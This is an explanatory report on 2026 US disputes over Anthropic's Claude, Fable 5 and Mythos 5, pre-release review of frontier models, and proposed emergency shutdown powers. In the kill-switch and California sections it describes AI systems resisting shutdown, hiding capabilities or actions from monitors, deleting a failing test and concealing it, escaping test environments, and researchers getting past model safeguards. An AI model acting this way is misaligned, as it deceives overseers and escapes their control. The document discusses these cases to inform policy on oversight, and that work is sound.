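American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. Anthropic's terms for military customers always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without a human decision. These limits were only contractual. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic could not see what the military asked Claude to do, and could not alter or shut down a model once the military had it. While the limits were in force, the Pentagon gave the company a Top Secret clearance and an agreement worth up to $200 million.

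In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept those on autonomous killing and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance that AI makes possible. On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave him three days to agree. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth would either declare the company a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since Claude would have to be both too dangerous to use and too important to do without.

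Anthropic refused on February 26. The next afternoon, President Trump told every federal agency in a social media post to stop using the company's technology. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. The equivalent in the triage example would be a health minister forbidding every hospital supplier to trade with a developer because it refused to let hospitals use its system on children.

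Agencies obeyed within days, including some that Congress had designed to be independent of the president. On February 28 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission turned down a request to use a Claude model, saying its use was "strictly prohibited". The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, told staff to take Claude off its website. The government's records from before that week contained no concern about Anthropic as a supply chain risk.

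### Two statutes and two courts

Hegseth made the formal designation on March 3, using two statutes. Anthropic challenged them in different courts.

| | 10 USC 3252 | 41 USC 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Defence legislation of 2010 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Whose sabotage or manipulation it covers | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Court | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington |
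| Result | Designation ruled unlawful on August 27, 2026 | Exclusion upheld on September 25, 2026, by two votes to one |

Section 3252 lets a defence secretary skip the usual procedure for barring a contractor, because Congress wrote it with foreign spies and saboteurs in mind. The secretary must instead consult procurement officials, find in writing that nothing less intrusive would work, and tell congressional committees which alternatives he considered. Pentagon regulations also require a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence.

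Hegseth discussed no alternatives in his letters to Congress. The risk assessment was a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the under secretary for research, who was also negotiating the contract with Anthropic. Michael wrote that the risk had grown when Anthropic insisted on its terms, and again when the company became "increasingly hostile" in the press. Two days later he emailed Amodei a new draft of the contract and said they were "very close here".

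The Pentagon had a security argument. Michael feared that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. He said Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon at a meeting in December 2025 to call them in real time if it needed an exception to one of the limits. A commander can't wait for a supplier to answer the phone during a battle. But the evidence showed that Anthropic could not access a model running on military systems, and the government's lawyers later dropped the concern about interference during an operation. They argued instead that the company might poison a future version. The Pentagon and its contractors test every new version before using it, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than other AI models.

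Judge Rita Lin had suspended the measures in March, and on August 27 she ruled against the government on most claims. She held that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. She found that an open disagreement about contract terms is not sabotage, and that Hegseth had failed to follow the procedure in section 3252. The government admitted that no law allowed him to ban contractors from all dealings with Anthropic. Lin rejected the broad claim that Trump's directive exceeded his constitutional powers. She also left the Pentagon free to use ordinary means to stop buying Claude.

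The Washington court reached the opposite result under the 2018 law, refusing in April to suspend the exclusion while the case continued. In the order, quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026), the judges acknowledged that a refusal by Anthropic had prompted the designation. But the United States was at war with Iran, and the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against interfering with how the military obtained AI, as Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* recounts.

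At the hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas said the model was "still unpredictable" and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. In September, they formed the majority and found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view that keeping Claude in its systems was a risk the law covered, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

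The difference in wording helps explain the two results, because a court applying the 2018 law does not have to find that Anthropic is an adversary. But every large AI model is unpredictable, so if unpredictability and distrust are enough, a defence secretary could exclude almost any AI supplier that displeases him. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). It also objected that Hegseth had skipped the notice and chance to respond that the 2018 law normally requires. An agency can postpone the notice when national security is urgent, but Hegseth had spent three months negotiating through his officials and had then set the deadline himself.

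In *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), the Computer and Communications Industry Association, a trade group that had supported Anthropic in court, also objected to the ruling, warning that it leaves contractors unsure what might make them a supply chain risk. On the other side, Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argued that Judge Lin had given too little weight to the uncertainty the military faces when an essential supplier reserves control over lawful uses. He agreed with her that the words "national security" cannot end a court's review. His argument is a good reason for the Pentagon to choose another supplier, which Lin's ruling allows, but it does less to explain why the Pentagon needed to call Anthropic a security risk.

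The appeals court does not seem to have decided whether to rehear the case by November 20, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that it probably would. He pointed to three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings favouring the executive. A victory would now be of limited help to Anthropic at the Pentagon, which has stopped using its products. Officials ordered their removal in early March, with a 180-day deadline that passed about three weeks before the September ruling.

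### The export order, June 9 to June 30

Meanwhile, Anthropic's relationship with the rest of the government had improved. In April the company announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding security flaws in software, and briefed officials on it before giving anyone outside the company access. News reports said the National Security Agency (NSA), which is part of the Pentagon, had begun using it. Two months later, the second order concerned a new version of the model.

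| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| June 9 | Anthropic released two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| June 12 | The Commerce Department required a licence for any foreign person's access to them, and Anthropic shut both down worldwide |
| June 26 | Commerce exempted "certain trusted partners" and some foreign employees, for Mythos 5 only |
| June 30 | Commerce withdrew the requirement, with commitments from Anthropic attached |

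The order of June 12 was an is-informed letter, a private letter in which the Commerce Department tells one company that it now needs an export licence. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed it. Just Security notes that Commerce has often sent such letters to makers of chips and chipmaking equipment about particular customers in China. The letters let the government act before a suspicious shipment leaves, without alerting the buyer. This one covered all foreign nationals, wherever they were, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States.

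According to public reports summarised in Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an American company had warned senior officials that researchers could get past the models' safeguards. Someone who did so could use the models to find unknown software flaws and write working code to exploit them. Anthropic replied that the weaknesses were minor and that other companies' models had them too.

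Anthropic switched the models off for everybody because it could not tell foreign users from American ones at short notice, although the letter did not order a worldwide shutdown. An export law did not suit the danger officials described, because if Anthropic had been able to check nationalities, an American criminal could have kept using a model with broken safeguards. The shutdown prevented that, but it also took the models away from people who were using them to find and repair flaws. The June 26 exemption restored access for some of them. Anthropic said the government had approved Mythos 5 for some American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure.

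Fable 5, which the second letter did not mention, stayed offline for another four days. Commerce withdrew the requirement after about two and a half weeks of negotiations. S&P Global (2026) describes the outcome as a partial reversal. Commitments a company makes to get an order lifted bind only that company, so no new rule applied to rivals with equally capable models.

Anthropic had to persuade the department that had sent the letter, whereas a nuclear company that receives an immediate order can put its evidence before a panel.

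### Treating a chatbot's answer as an export

The letter cited two legal grounds. One was section 4817(b)(1) of title 50 of the US Code, part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. It lets Commerce place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, including by telling an individual company that it needs a licence. The other was section 744.22(b) of the export regulations in title 15, which lets Commerce require a licence for a particular export if there is an unacceptable risk that the item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

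Both provisions apply to exports, and it is not obvious that Anthropic was exporting anything. If a lawyer in Toronto asks Fable 5 to summarise a contract, the model runs on a server in the United States and the summary is sent to her. The weights never leave the server, and she could not rebuild the model from the summary. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, Commerce had said that using software remotely in this way is not an export if the customer receives no controlled technology or source code. The law firm Mayer Brown notes that companies relied widely on them and that the opinions were still on the department's website in late June.

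A bill in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give the Commerce Department power over remote access. The bill is evidence that the department lacks that power now, though legislatures sometimes pass laws just to remove doubt.

The letter was also new in treating a whole model as controlled technology. The abandoned AI diffusion rule had applied to a model's weights but not to the rest of the model. The export regulations define "technology" as information, such as drawings for a missile engine, that is required to develop, produce or use another item. The letter did not identify any item whose development, production or use required Fable 5 or Mythos 5.

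Commerce's case was stronger on the facts than on the law. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the department a factual basis to worry about foreign intelligence services. But the firm calls the worldwide licence requirement unprecedented, and a risk involving China and Russia does not easily justify applying it to a Canadian lawyer. Commerce could use the same reasoning to demand licences for many other online services, especially tools that security researchers use to test networks.

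In *Legion LegalTech, Corp. v. United States*, an Anthropic customer that had used Fable 5 and has employees in Canada asked a federal court to cancel the letter and block its enforcement. The company argued, among other things, that Commerce had exceeded the powers Congress gave it. Such claims matter more in export cases because those cases are exempt from the ordinary form of court review. After the tariff ruling of February 2026, judges may also be less willing to find a large new power in an old statute.

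But Commerce withdrew the requirement before most courts could have ruled, and a judge may decide that there is nothing left to block. The same difficulty arose with the 90-day orders to power plants. Lifting an order early spares the people affected, but it can also let the agency avoid a ruling that would stop it from issuing another.

### The hearing in Congress

In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, confirmed in testimony to the House Foreign Affairs Committee that the order had not gone through an interagency review, and said none was necessary. The State, Defense and Energy departments review export licence applications, but Commerce does not need their approval to issue is-informed letters.

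This is a fair description of the usual practice with these letters. It is less convincing for a letter based on section 4817, because under that section several departments identify emerging technologies together, with a period for public comment. An interagency review might also have shown Commerce officials the downsides of a shutdown. Government agencies were among the users of Mythos, and the Energy and Defense departments have hacking experts, which an export office lacks.

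Kessler's account of the risk assessment was vague. Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat, asked about a Wall Street Journal report that Andy Jassy, the head of Amazon, had raised concerns with the White House before the letter. Kessler would neither confirm nor deny the report, but said the letter "wasn't based on a phone call" but on "our evaluation of the risks". When she asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he replied that CAISI, the department's testing centre, did such assessments. According to S&P Global, he did not cite a specific CAISI report on the two models. CAISI may well have tested them, but without its findings nobody outside the government can compare the danger with the response.

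Members of both parties were critical but wanted different things. Jayapal objected to ad hoc enforcement. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, said that major policies increasingly take the form of private letters to single companies instead of open rules that apply equally to all. Keith Self, a Republican, asked whether Congress should examine the bureau's policies before giving it more money for enforcement. The bureau wanted $301 million, up from $122 million. Kessler replied that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security". Another Republican, Bill Huizenga, complained that the bureau had not acted on a request from four committee chairmen to deal with other risky sectors, such as chipmaking equipment and undersea cables.

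Ami Bera, a Democrat, praised Anthropic's cooperation and asked how the government could make the next developer come forward. Kessler said companies now knew that his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the voluntary process. This was the clearest official statement that the export order also served as a warning to other developers.

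On the day of the shutdown, Anthropic wrote that officials should be able to "block unsafe deployments" through a process set out in law that is "transparent, fair, clear and grounded in technical facts". It said the letter did not meet that standard.

### GPT-5.6

OpenAI had planned to release its next model, GPT-5.6, to all its customers on June 26, while Anthropic's models were still under the export order. Officials asked for a smaller release after OpenAI showed them the model, so the company began with a preview for a small group of partners whose names it had given to the government. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced this as "bad news". According to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Axios reported on July 8 that the administration had approved a broad launch.

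No law required OpenAI to agree, and the government issued no order that a court could have reviewed. OpenAI called the preview a short-term step and the best way to make the model more widely available within weeks. A staged release can also be good practice when a model can find flaws in the software that runs hospitals and banks, because it gives their engineers a head start on criminals.

The preview lasted 12 days until the reported approval, and Anthropic's order lasted 18. If each day of restriction harms a developer equally, agreeing to the preview is less harmful only when the chance of an order after a refusal is more than 12 in 18, or two in three. In practice, a much lower chance can still persuade a developer to agree, because it keeps some customers during a preview and cannot know in advance that an order will end after 18 days. If it expected an order to last 60 days, a one-in-five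 chance would be enough.

The companies' representatives were reluctant to press the White House for explanations for fear of facing export controls themselves, according to Politico reporting relayed in PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026). Paul Lekas of the Software & Information Industry Association, a trade group, asked for a formal process to replace one-off licences. Saif Khan, who had advised President Biden on technology, called the approvals "opaque, almost vibes-based" and said the result was close to a complete moratorium on new releases. If he meant a lasting halt, he exaggerated, because both companies' models were available again within two weeks. His stronger criticism was that officials had dismissed the risks for so long that they had not hired the experts they needed to judge these models.

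### Executive Order 14409

The voluntary process that Kessler mentioned comes from Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which Trump signed on June 2, ten days before the export letter. The order gave officials 60 days to set up a review for "covered frontier models", which it links to advanced hacking abilities but does not otherwise define. Officials were to develop a classified set of tests, and the director of the NSA decides which models are covered.

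The order describes a process with several steps:

- A developer may ask the government whether a model still under development is covered.
- If it is, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure.
- The developer and the government choose those partners together.

The 30 days therefore come before the limited release, and the order sets no time limit for moving from limited to public release. It also gives companies no rights they could enforce in court, so if officials asked for a third month, a developer could only refuse and accept the consequences.

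Section 3(c) states that nothing in the section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The export letter did not technically contradict this, because Commerce relied on other laws. But a developer reading section 3(c) on June 2 would not have expected that it might need a licence on June 12.

The Congressional Research Service says early access could help officials discover how a model might be abused in time to fix it. It also notes that 30 days may be too short to find every danger, and that spies would target a government store of confidential details about frontier models. Developers who take part may face probing questions about how they built and trained their models.

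### The unpublished framework

A White House official confirmed on August 3 that the framework was finished but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The next day, representatives of more than ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, went to the White House to review it. *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026), in the Chinese news outlet Yicai, reported that the White House said it would disclose the details only to the companies attending. Some participants were still discussing whether they needed another meeting, so it was unclear how final the text was. The national cyber director, the treasury secretary and the commerce secretary led the work together.

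Just before the meeting, five Democratic senators had asked the White House what standards it used to judge models and why it had restricted Anthropic's. They wanted Congress to write public rules.

The framework covers only closed models, which customers use through the developer's own service. Officials told the companies that for now they would not ask for tests of open models, whose weights anyone can download, according to 高 and to Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*. Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia had argued against early restrictions on open models, saying that such models increase competition and help people defend their networks.

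The exemption for open models is odd on safety grounds, because a developer cannot recall an open model, which makes testing before release more important. The practical argument for the exemption is that Chinese developers also publish powerful open models, so an American review would slow down only their American competitors. This makes sense as long as open models are clearly less dangerous than closed ones, but the framework leaves out the tests that could confirm this.

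Smaller developers also object to the secrecy of the review framework. Stan (2026) noted in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that large companies had read the rules, while open-source developers were mostly left out of the preview. A start-up planning a model for next year may not know whether the government will want to review it. A coalition of left- and right-wing groups asked the White House to publish the framework.

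The White House had not done so by September 10, as CBS News reported, or by October 13, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders still did not know. The unknowns included which models the framework covers, who has access to it, and whether it stops American developers from sharing models with other governments. A ban on sharing could keep new models from Britain's AI Security Institute.

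The government can reasonably keep its hacking tests secret, because a developer could train a model to do badly on published tests, and criminals would learn from them which abilities officials fear most. But it could still publish the procedure, the deadlines and how it chooses partners, much as the FDA published its vaccine standard in 2020. If the framework is secret, only the participants can tell whether officials have followed their own rules or made an exception for a favoured company.

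### Whether the framework works as a licence

Think tanks with very different politics have concluded that the executive order in practice created an involuntary system of preapproval. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, which generally favours lighter regulation, argued this on June 26. Its author had predicted this outcome when Trump signed the order, and saw the treatment of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 as confirmation. The left-leaning Center for American Progress reached the same view in August. Jessica Ji of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Yicai that a company cannot refuse once the White House considers its model a security risk.

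Developers have reasons to take part in the voluntary framework besides the threat of export controls. *#163 A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, a newsletter by hightechir, points out that a developer has to approach the government to learn whether its model is covered, because the tests are classified. Taking part is also commercially valuable because the government helps choose who gets early access. However, the newsletter raises the possibility that the framework could become irrelevant if nothing forces companies to use it.

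As of autumn 2026, the evidence that the framework worked as a licence in practice was suggestive but thin. It consisted mainly of one export order and one delayed launch, both in June, before officials had finished the framework. If a developer ignored the process and released a covered model without repercussions, that would be good evidence against this view. So would an official promise not to use export controls against companies that decline to take part, but Kessler's testimony implied the opposite.

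If this arrangement is a licence, it lacks the usual protections. A company and its neighbours can both challenge a decision on a reactor licence in court, for example. GPT-5.6 went on general release with the government's approval, but the government published no decision, and nobody had a procedure for objecting, whether they thought the model too dangerous or the delay unjustified.

The Center for American Progress worries mostly about favouritism. It imagines a president who secretly gives one political party early access to a new model before an election, or who holds back one company's model while allowing a model from a competitor in which his family has invested. These cases are hypothetical, and nobody has shown that the administration did anything like this. They are harder to dismiss because a court found, in the Pentagon dispute, that the government punished Anthropic for its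 criticism. Just Security reported speculation that the export order was also aimed at Anthropic, but no court has found that it was, and the partial reopening on June 26 suggests that officials were at least trying to separate safer users from riskier ones.

The centre concedes that the order against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. It proposes giving presidents a clear power to restrict a model temporarily, with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and a way for Congress to reverse the decision. Developers could then contest a mistaken order, and officials facing a real danger could act without first having to treat a model as an export.

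## Proposed emergency powers over AI models, June to December 2026

In August 2026, the Center for American Progress called for a clear power to temporarily restrict a dangerous model. Congress already had two bills that would create such a power. Anthropic, California and the British government also made proposals between June and November. The American proposals would let officials stop a model, but none would let them release one that had failed a safety check. They differ mainly in what danger officials must show, and in whether a judge decides before or after the model goes offline. None had become law by early December.

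### The Homeland Security bill

Representatives Ted Lieu (D) and Nathaniel Moran (R) introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the break-in at Hugging Face. The bill would require the largest developers to keep the technical ability to shut down their systems, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, which supports the bill, argued that no law now guarantees that these companies can stop a malfunctioning model (Roll Call, *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*, 2026).

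The bill covers a commercial system if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million and the company earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The homeland security secretary could act after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) lists four kinds:

- Someone or something interferes with a lawful instruction to shut the system down.
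- The system does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
- The system hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- The system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

The secretary could not act on a warning alone, because the incident must already have occurred. But only the second kind of incident requires harm. A coding assistant that deleted a failing test and hid this from a monitor might qualify as the third kind. The main protection against an excessive order is the requirement that it be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident. The bill sets no standard of proof.

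The bill does not count incidents during structured testing. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the attack on Hugging Face began inside an OpenAI test and involved an unreleased model, so the bill might not have covered the event that prompted it. The bill would also have been hard to use against Anthropic in June. Anthropic said that Amazon researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards, which raises fears of misuse but does not mean the model had escaped control.

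A company that receives an order has 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider. The secretary must answer within five days, and silence counts as a refusal. The deadline resembles the one in aviation, but here the official who issued the order also hears the objection. The company can challenge the order in the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days. The court has no deadline to rule, and the order stays in force unless the court suspends it.

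The order has no expiry date. The secretary must report it to Congress, but the bill sets no deadline for doing so. The company must tell its users as far as practicable. Nobody has to publish the order or the reasons for it. Defying the order could cost up to $20 million a day, about fifteen times the daily revenue of a system that just meets the $500 million threshold.

The bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee at the end of November. House Democrats elected Lieu chair of their caucus on November 18, and he wanted Congress to pass the bill before its session ends in early January. Otherwise a member will have to reintroduce it.

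### The FRONTIER Act

The main rival bill, from the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, would regulate frontier developers more generally, requiring them to publish safety information and the largest to hire government-licensed evaluators. Section 8 would give the commerce secretary an emergency power to restrict a model's release, its use inside the company or its development. The Homeland Security bill, by contrast, does not cover a model that a company keeps to itself.

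The commerce secretary would have to find an "imminent catastrophic risk", which Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains as one that is present or impending. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must do this by helping someone make or release a weapon, by attacking or committing serious crimes without meaningful human oversight, or by evading control. Help with a weapon doesn't count if it is publicly available elsewhere. In June, Anthropic said that other companies' models had the same weaknesses as its own, which would have mattered under this definition.

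The secretary could first issue a provisional order on a preliminary determination. The developer would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the secretary explained in writing why the danger was too immediate to wait. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a provisional order lasts at most 45 days. The developer has 10 days to request a hearing, and the secretary then has 30 days to decide. The government must show that "adequate evidence" supports the order, much as Nuclear Regulatory Commission staff must, but the secretary chooses the hearing officer.

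A final order requires a written finding with facts and reasons. It lasts 90 days, and the secretary can renew it any number of times by making a new finding based on current facts. This is better than the law on power plants, under which the Energy Department renewed orders by asserting that the original conditions persisted. However, the same official makes every finding, and later renewals need no wider support than the first, whereas Ackerman's scheme requires rising majorities.

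Until the secretary issues a final order, the bill lets courts hear only claims that the law itself violates the Constitution. If the secretary issued a provisional order on March 1 and let it lapse on April 15 without making it final, no court could decide whether the secretary had enough evidence. The export order against Anthropic lasted 18 days, so a similar order under this bill could begin and end without any review by a judge. The bill does bar the secretary from issuing another provisional order on the same facts.

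Once an order is final, a developer can challenge it in the federal district court in Washington, which must set a schedule within 10 days. The judge may cancel the order if it is arbitrary or unlawful. The secretary must send Congress a copy of every order within three days. The secretary must also publish final orders and renewals, with redactions where necessary, but the public might never see a provisional order.

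Section 8 would also be the only way for any federal official, "including the President", to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A restriction imposed by another route would be unenforceable, and the developer could sue. Congress would therefore write into law a version of Chachko's presumption that a specific statute displaces a general one. But the clause covers only restrictions imposed because of such a risk, so a commerce secretary who cited the danger of foreign intelligence services obtaining an item, as in the June letter, could argue that it did not apply.

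Evaluators who find an imminent catastrophic risk must refer it to the commerce secretary within 72 hours. The secretary must consult a new under secretary for AI security, but does not need that official's agreement. The evaluators and the under secretary can therefore warn the secretary, but they cannot stop a model themselves or prevent the secretary from stopping one.

LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists the bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Its original text would bar states from imposing new duties on AI developers for transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. On November 19 Trahan outlined a revision that would keep state laws with stronger public protections, but the new text had not appeared by the end of the month, Broadband Breakfast reported. The change could affect the bill's chances because Lieu, who joins the House Democratic leadership in January,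 opposes making federal standards a ceiling on state requirements.

### Anthropic's framework and draft bill

On June 10, two days before the export order, Anthropic published a policy framework asking for government powers over companies like itself. The framework would give governments legal authority to block dangerous models and tie fines to a company's worldwide revenue, according to Constantin (2026) in *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*.

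Republican senators John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democratic senator Amy Klobuchar came close to proposing a bill on advanced AI in July, but disagreements with Anthropic delayed it. Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D) were close to*, relaying a report by Punchbowl, said that Anthropic objected to giving the Commerce Department an ongoing injunction power. Anthropic also wanted the bill to require public disclosures about risks. In September, Semafor reported that the senators might introduce the bill within about a week. Companies and advocacy groups were commenting on a draft that the public had not seen.

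On October 16 Politico published a bill that Anthropic had been circulating confidentially in Congress. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reported that the bill would let the government block a model only if it showed a court an imminent catastrophic risk. The test resembles the one in the FRONTIER Act, but a judge would apply it before the model went offline. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress. The draft would not require evaluators to be licensed, and it would override some state laws. Anthropic admitted that its wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

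The June framework and the October draft are compatible, since a government can block a model by going to court. Anthropic also had an obvious interest in the choice of procedure, because letting the government act before a judge rules shifts the burden from the public, which bears the risk while a case is pending, to the developer and its customers. Still, a court hearing has advantages for outsiders, since judges usually give public reasons and the developer can answer the government's evidence before anybody loses access.

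### California, from a vetoed duty to a shutdown power

California's legislature had passed SB 1047 two years earlier. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut them down completely, and the state's attorney general could have sued those that broke the rules. It would also have required a yearly outside audit and given the attorney general access to the unredacted report, according to LegiPlex. It would not have let state officials order a shutdown on their own authority.

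Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He objected that it singled out models for their size and cost, regardless of whether people used them in risky settings. He then asked a group of experts, including the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, to help develop "workable guardrails", according to TechRepublic's *California Needs AI Law to Protect from 'Irreversible Harms,' Experts Say*.

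The result was SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) lists a duty to publish safety frameworks and a system for reporting serious incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. A California State Assembly analysis, written while legislators were still amending the bill, noted that it dealt with shutdown only through disclosure. Unlike SB 1047, the bill did not require developers to keep the technical ability to stop a model.

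On November 18, 2026, Newsom released recommendations that go further than the bill he had vetoed. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) proposes that companies develop verified plans for shutting down their models, and that the state be able to "order an immediate shutdown in an emergency". California would also set minimum safety standards, require independent testing during training and after release, and gain the power to limit AI that designs its own successors. To justify these measures, the announcement cites dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses in outside systems.

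The announcement's summary of the recommendations does not define an emergency or name a standard of proof, and it does not mention a time limit, an appeal or a duty to publish orders. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, on a commercial site about managing AI risk, criticised both the California and federal proposals for leaving their triggers undefined. That criticism is fair of California's summary but less fair of the two House bills, which define their triggers at length, even if some of the definitions are too broad.

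The legislature would have to turn the recommendations into law. Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so the next governor will probably decide whether to sign any bill. The original FRONTIER Act would block many of the proposed standards and tests. A power to order a shutdown might still be allowed, because it does not clearly fall under any of the three subjects on which the bill restricts the states. A state order could have effects well beyond California, because Anthropic and OpenAI are based in San Francisco.

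### Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill

In mid-October the British government added a clause on AI to a bill to protect essential services from cyberattacks. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) describes "very broad discretion" to inspect AI companies, test their systems and require developers to run tests, with sanctions for those that refuse. A developer based in any country could come under the law as a critical supplier if an energy company or data centre used its model.

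The clause mainly lets the government find out whether a model is dangerous. The government can therefore use it when a model has a role in essential services, without showing that a disaster is near. But the bill already let ministers direct regulated companies on national security grounds, and that power might apply to developers that become critical suppliers.

Smith, who opposes the clause, complains that the government introduced it at the last main stage for amendments, which probably leaves Parliament one day, October 26, to examine it. She also fears that developers will release models later in Britain, citing research by the Centre for the Governance of AI that found companies had delayed or withheld 7 percent of model releases in Britain, and 11 percent in the EU, compared with the United States. Those delays happened before the clause existed, so they are evidence that regulation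 may delay releases, but not of how much delay this clause would add. Her objection about scrutiny is stronger, because she mentions no emergency that would have prevented a longer debate.

### Whether fear of catastrophe makes emergency powers normal

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, published a warning about such proposals on the day Anthropic's draft became public. *The Emergency Need to Limit Emergency Powers* (Frazier, 2026) argues that growing fear of an AI catastrophe could make it normal for state and federal officials to invoke emergency powers before any emergency has occurred.

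Other emergency powers have been used this way, including the energy secretary's power over old coal plants. Officials could be even more tempted to do the same with AI, because developers keep releasing more capable models, whereas a cold spell ends. An official could describe each new generation of models as an impending danger.

The warning applies differently to the two House bills. The Homeland Security bill requires an incident, but some incidents that harm nobody qualify. The FRONTIER Act allows action before any incident, and it sets no limit in days on what counts as "impending". Judges might read that word strictly, as the appeals court read "emergency" in the Michigan power plant case, but they could do so only after a final order.

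However, officials must be able to use an emergency power before a catastrophe happens. If a model is about to help someone release a pathogen, officials need to act before people fall ill. Frazier's warning is therefore a better argument for limiting an emergency power than for refusing to create one.

People who want officials to act first reply that courts can be too slow. The appeals court ruled on the first Campbell order sixteen months after it took effect, and a cyberattack can spread in hours. But courts can also act quickly. Judge Lin suspended the Pentagon's measures against Anthropic in the same month that Hegseth made the formal designation. A federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order within a day, in some cases without hearing the other side. Congress could also set deadlines, as it did for emergency orders in aviation. A bigger difficulty is that a judge who has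 only a few hours to review secret technical evidence may simply believe the government.

### Court first or order first

Suppose officials receive a warning that a widely used model can help attackers disable a power grid. Under a court-first rule, the model stays available until a judge decides. Under an order-first rule, it goes offline at once and a judge decides later. Let p be the chance that the warning is true, r the daily chance of disaster if it is, H the harm from that disaster, c the daily cost of a wrongful shutdown and T the number of days until the ruling. If the judge always decides correctly, the expected cost of waiting is roughly

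Court first: p × r × H × T

Order first: (1 − p) × c × T

If a truly dangerous model has a one in 1,000 chance each day of causing a $50 billion disaster, each day it runs has an expected cost of $50 million. In the same example, a wrongful shutdown costs the developer and its customers $10 million a day.

| Chance that the warning is true | Days until the ruling | Court first | Order first |
|---|---|---|---|
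| 10 percent | 60 | $300 million | $540 million |
| 10 percent | 5 | $25 million | $45 million |
| 30 percent | 60 | $900 million | $420 million |
| 30 percent | 5 | $75 million | $35 million |

Ordering first has the lower expected loss when p exceeds c / (c + rH), which is one in six with these numbers. A warning with a p of 10 percent should therefore go to court first, and one with a p of 30 percent justifies an immediate order.

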